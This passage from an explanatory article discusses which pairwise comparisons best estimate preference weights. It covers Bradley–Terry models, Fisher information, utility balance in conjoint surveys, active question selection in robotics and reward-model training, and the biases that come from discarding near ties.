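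In another poll, the researchers tested near-copies by moving a random budget part of the way towards the participant's ideal and asking which of the two versions was better. When they moved it a tenth of the way, 77% of answers favoured the version closer to the ideal. For larger moves the figure was between 85% and 93%, with no clear upward trend. People were less reliable with the smallest changes but still far from random. Some of these pairs may hardly have differed, because the poll rounded amounts to multiples of five.

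A linear score also fails when it is centred on a person's ideal budget. Value is highest there, so any move away from it makes the budget worse. If the peak is smooth, the slope there is zero, and the model predicts no difference between any two budgets. If the peak is sharp, the slope changes abruptly and no finite b exists. In both cases the trusted range around the ideal is empty. A linear score is more likely to be reliable for budgets that all deviate from the ideal in the same direction on each issue, such as those that all spend too much on defence and too little on health.

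People were much more consistent when they did not have to weigh one issue against another. In a poll where one budget was at least as close to the ideal on every issue, without overshooting it, 66 of 87 participants chose the closer budget every time. A model with a fixed weight for each issue matched all the answers of only 12 of 65 participants, and a model with one weight for spending too much and another for spending too little did so for none of 65.

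## Which pairs teach a linear model most?

People who design surveys and learning algorithms often seek out near ties, even though these pairs fall outside the trusted range because a single answer about them is unreliable. In the Bradley–Terry model, an answer is least predictable when the two options have equal scores, and the less predictable an answer is, the more it teaches us. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. Entropy sampling, a common rule, therefore picks the pairs for which the current model predicts a choice rate closest to 50%.

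This is good advice for estimating the difference between two scores, but it can be bad advice for estimating how much weight people give to an attribute.

### Scores and weights

Fisher information measures how much one answer can be expected to reveal about an unknown number θ. If a person picks x over y with probability p, it equals

(dp/dθ)² / (p(1 − p))

The numerator is large if a small change in θ would change the choice rate a lot. The denominator is the variance of a single answer. After n independent answers, the standard error of a good estimate of θ is about 1/√(n × information).

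In the Bradley–Terry model, the choice rate rises with the score difference at a rate of p(1 − p), so the information about the score difference is also p(1 − p). It peaks at 0.25 when p is 50%. Now suppose that the options differ in one attribute by an amount x, and the score difference is the attribute's weight times x. A small change in the weight changes the score difference by x times as much, so the information about the weight is

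x² p(1 − p)

The table shows both quantities for a true weight of 1. The last column gives the number of answers needed for a standard error of 0.1.

| Attribute difference x | Choice rate | Information about the score difference | Information about the weight | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.248 | 0.010 | 10,100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.197 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.439 | 230 |
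| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.283 | 350 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.089 | 1,130 |

Pairs are most informative when the options differ by about 2.4, where people choose the better option about 92% of the time. One answer about such a pair provides as much information as 44 answers about options that differ by 0.2. Raising the weight from 1 to 1.1 would raise the choice rate by 1.7 percentage points at a difference of 2.4, but by only half a point at 0.2. Answers also vary less at 2.4.

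The best attribute difference is smaller for people who choose more consistently. For someone with half as much noise, the weight is 2 and the best difference is 1.2.

### Near ties between very different options

Choices between near-copies reveal little about the weights because the attribute differences, x, are small. But a near tie can also come from large differences that cancel out. Suppose the weights of two attributes are 1 and 0.5, and one option has three units more of the first attribute and six units less of the second. The scores are equal, so p(1 − p) is at its maximum of 0.25. If we knew the first weight, each answer would provide 36 × 0.25 = 9 units of information about the second.

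However, we can learn only the ratio of the weights from this pair, because weights of 2 and 1 would also predict a choice rate of 50%. To learn the overall scale, we need pairs in which one option is better. The information about a factor that multiplies all the weights is d² p(1 − p), where d is the score difference and p is the predicted choice rate. This is at most 0.44 for any pair.

A mixture of pairs works well. With 100 answers about the pair above and 100 about options that differ by 2.4 in the first attribute only, the standard errors of the two weights are 0.15 and 0.08. If we collect 100 answers about options that differ by 0.2 in the first attribute and 100 about options that differ by 0.2 in the second, both standard errors are about 1, so the estimates are nearly useless.

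Survey designers call the search for near ties "utility balance". Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, calculated that it reduces the number of respondents needed for a given accuracy by 10% to 50%. But they traded it off against three other principles. One of these, minimal overlap, requires the options in a question to share as few attribute levels as possible, which rules out near-copies.

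These calculations assume that large trade-offs are no noisier than small ones. That assumption fails for the person in the earlier example, whose weights for speed and battery life fluctuate. Suppose one laptop has one unit more speed and two units less battery life than another, and this person values them equally on average. If the weights were fixed, making both differences five times as large would provide 25 times as much information about the trade-off. With the fluctuating weights, it provides only 19% more. The pairs that look most informative in a linear pairwise model are also those where its predictions are most likely to be wrong.

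### Even splits that reveal little

For a difference-based model with some other curve F, the information about the score difference d is F′(d)² / (F(d)(1 − F(d))). If people cannot detect differences below a threshold, F is flat near zero, so F′ is 0 there. Each answer is then as unpredictable as possible but gives no information about d. For example, no number of comparisons between neighbouring cups would show how much Luce's coffee drinker likes sugar.

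Inattention has a similar effect. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing shows that an answer provides β² p(1 − p) units of information about the considered difference in value, where β is the attention multiplier. The maximum is 0.25 with full attention and 0.0025 when β is 0.1. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on robot learning, gives each attribute its own multiplier in each question. If someone compares two flats by rent alone, the multiplier for the garden is zero, and the answer provides no information about how much they value a garden.

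Xing also calculates how many answers it takes to find out which option is better. Suppose we know that the difference in value is either +δ or −δ. The evidence that one answer provides, measured by how far apart the two cases' probabilities are, is at most (βδ)²/2. The evidence from independent answers adds up, so any method needs on the order of 1/(β²δ²) of them. More precisely, to keep the risk of a wrong conclusion at or below α in either case, the number of answers must be at least

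4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

With full attention, a difference of 0.1 and a 5% risk, the minimum is 324. Taking the majority's choice would require about 1,080. Halving either the difference or people's attention quadruples both numbers. Choosing questions more cleverly doesn't help if it leaves people's attention unchanged.

Position bias is most damaging when the options are close. If the option with more of the attribute is always on the right, and people favour the right by 0.1 in log-odds (enough to give it 52.5% of the choices between equal options), a model that ignores position estimates a true weight of 1 as 1 + 0.1/x, where x is the difference in the attribute. The estimate is 1.5 for options that differ by 0.2 but only 1.04 for options that differ by 2.4. Randomizing the sides prevents most of this error, but a strong habit still makes answers less informative. Someone who takes the right-hand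 item 95% of the time when the options are equal provides about a fifth as much information about a near tie as an unbiased person, even if we know about the habit.

Careless answers, however, reduce the information from clear pairs more than from close ones. When people pick the better option 92% of the time, most of the information comes from how rarely they pick the worse one, and a few random answers can easily obscure that rate. If people answer 30% of questions by tossing a coin, the information from options that differ by 0.2 falls by about half, and the information from options that differ by 2.4 falls by about three quarters. The most informative difference drops to about 1.7. Moderate differences are therefore safer than the table suggests.

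### The dispute over balanced questions

Market researchers have argued about utility balance for decades. They use conjoint analysis, which estimates how much people value each product feature from answers about whole products. One popular program, Sawtooth Software's Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, shows a person two products that are as nearly equal as possible according to that person's earlier answers. The person then rates how strongly they prefer one to the other.

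Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, found that this procedure distorts the weights. They simulated 1,000 people with known weights for ten product features, including price. The estimates were all too high, generally by a larger percentage for less important features. A true weight of 10 came out as 11.8 and a true weight of 100 as 111.6. Because the weight on price was also too high, a feature worth $150 to buyers seemed to be worth only $142. A company that could add this feature for $145 would have wrongly left it out.

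Hauser and Toubia explain the distortion as a winner's curse, like that of a bidder who wins an auction by overestimating the prize. Among many possible pairs, the one with the smallest estimated gap is likely to be one whose gap the program underestimated from earlier answers. The person's next answer then tends to show a larger preference than the program predicted, which pushes the weights up. The distortion disappeared when the researchers kept the same questions but generated new random errors for the answers.

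The balanced questions were also 26.5% less efficient than a fixed set in which the features varied independently. This is because the program asks for ratings rather than choices. In the standard model of ratings, the noise is the same for every pair, so there is no p(1 − p) term favoring near ties. If every pair were perfectly balanced, all the true ratings would be zero, and the ratings could be used to estimate the ratios of the weights but not their scale.

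In Hauser and Toubia's survey about laptop bags, the random error in the answers was 16% larger among the 80 people who answered the program's questions than among the 88 who answered a fixed set. Some researchers had hoped that people would think harder about difficult questions and make fewer errors. Hauser and Toubia consider the problems modest, since the distortion and the loss of efficiency were about as large as the ordinary error in people's answers. They also accept that balance can help when people simply choose one option, particularly if they choose consistently.

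### Questions that people can answer

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in robotics. In *Asking Easy Questions*, they describe a robot that needs to learn how fast its owner would like it to move. If the preferred speed could be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, a robot that tries to rule out half the range with one question would ask whether its owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, and most people couldn't tell the difference.

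Volume removal, the standard method at the time, was flawed because it counted a choice between two identical options as an optimal question, as Bıyık and colleagues proved. The method picked the question for which the person's actual answer had the lowest probability on average. With two options, this average can't be lower than 50%, and two identical options always reach that limit.

They proposed choosing the question with the highest value of

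uncertainty about the answer now − uncertainty that would remain if we knew the person's preferences

For identical options, both terms are one bit, so the answer provides no information. Suppose instead that half of the preferences a person might have would make them certain to choose the first option, and the other half the second. The first term is still one bit but the second is zero, so the answer provides one bit. The robot may therefore predict 50% because it doesn't yet know what the person wants, which is a good reason to ask, or because the person would have to guess, in which case the answer would tell it nothing.

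In tests with 15 people on simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot, participants found the questions chosen this way easier to answer. In the two simulated tasks where the researchers compared the results, people also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from these questions.

This method still depends on a correct model of how people choose. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested it and a simpler method, which picks the pair closest to a predicted tie, on simulated people making moral choices. When the noise was the same for every pair, the first method led to better predictions than random selection, even when the noise was high. The simpler method lost most of its advantage at high noise. When people's weights fluctuated from one choice to the next, neither method did much better than random selection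 unless the fluctuations were small.

Both methods also lost most or all of their advantage when the simulated people followed if-then rules that a linear model could not represent. When these people weighed ten attributes and changed their preferences after 20 or 30 questions, selected pairs were sometimes worse than random ones, because the selection relied on outdated answers.

### The best pairs depend on the goal

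Near ties are more useful if the goal is a ranking. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, simulated comparisons of items such as student essays, each with its own score and no measured attributes. At low to moderate noise, choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes gave the most accurate rankings. At the highest noise level, a rule designed to spread the items' scores apart worked better.

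Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make a strong case for asking about near ties when the goal is to identify the better option in every pair. An estimated score difference of 2 with a margin of error of 1.5 already shows which option is better, while a difference of 0.1 with a margin of 0.3 does not, even though the second estimate is more precise. Their method therefore chooses the pair whose margin of error most exceeds its estimated difference.

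The savings can be large. Suppose each of 100 pairs depends on a different weight, with 99 weights equal to 1 and one equal to 0.1. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, a method that measures every weight equally precisely needs about 10,000 answers, while Zhao and Jun's needs about 200. But under this goal, a mistake about a tiny difference counts as much as a mistake about a large one. Their analysis also assumes that the model is correct, and therefore that enough answers will settle any near tie, which isn't true if people can't detect the difference.

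For training reward models, Shen and colleagues recommend choosing pairs whose scores differ moderately and whose attributes differ in a wide variety of ways. They compared eight selection rules on two data sets and three language models. Two rules that maximize the Fisher information about all the weights together gave the most accurate and stable results. A reward model is a neural network, so they applied the formula only to its last layer, which is linear. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, cautions that researchers have not fully studied how accurate such approximations are.

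Other developers look for large differences. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 30 language models and selected pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. This matched or beat earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the data. But an AI model judged the pairs, so the experiment gives little evidence about human attention. The goal was also to train better language models, which may benefit from clear examples of good and bad answers even if these are not the best pairs for estimating weights.

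### What it costs to discard near ties

The effect of deleting near ties from the data depends on how researchers identify them. Suppose people choose the better option 60% of the time in every pair, and researchers collect ten answers for each. To remove apparent near ties, they keep only the pairs in which at least eight answers agree. About 18% of the pairs survive, and in these the better option gets 79% of the answers. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to them would estimate a score difference of 1.31 instead of 0.41. The estimate is higher because the filter kept the pairs whose answers happened to be lopsided.

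Leaving out reported ties can also inflate the scale, as it does in Rao and Kupper's model. The ratios between the weights change little, but the fitted model makes people seem more decisive than they are. Letting people say they are undecided, and including those answers in the model, avoids this.

Selecting pairs by attributes fixed beforehand doesn't cause this problem. A linear pairwise model describes how people choose given the options' attributes, and dropping every pair with an attribute difference below 0.2 doesn't change how people choose in the remaining pairs. Researchers can also exclude pairs with a small predicted gap in value if the prediction comes from a pilot study with other people. Hauser and Toubia note that the bias they describe does not arise when researchers adapt the questions between groups of respondents in this way.

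It is less clear how much harm comes from choosing each question based on the person's earlier answers. *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, a reply to Hauser and Toubia, argues that the selection can be ignored after the answers are collected, because the probability of those answers under each set of weights already contains all the relevant information. Estimates can still be too high on average over repeated surveys, as they were in Hauser and Toubia's simulations. The argument also applies only if the analysis includes all the answers that influenced the selection, so it doesn't justify deleting pairs because of how people answered.

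In one of their two methods, Zhao and Jun use the first round of answers only to decide which pairs to ask about, then collect new answers to the same pairs for the final estimate. This roughly doubles the number of answers. Jayasinghe and colleagues instead include some randomly chosen pairs, so they can prove that the estimates eventually converge on the true scores.

Even an unbiased rule for removing near ties loses information, and how much depends on which ones it removes. Deleting 100 answers about options that differ by 0.2 in one attribute loses about as much information about that attribute's weight as deleting two or three answers about options that differ by 2.4. Deleting near ties between very different options can lose far more, because those answers show how much of one attribute people will give up for another.
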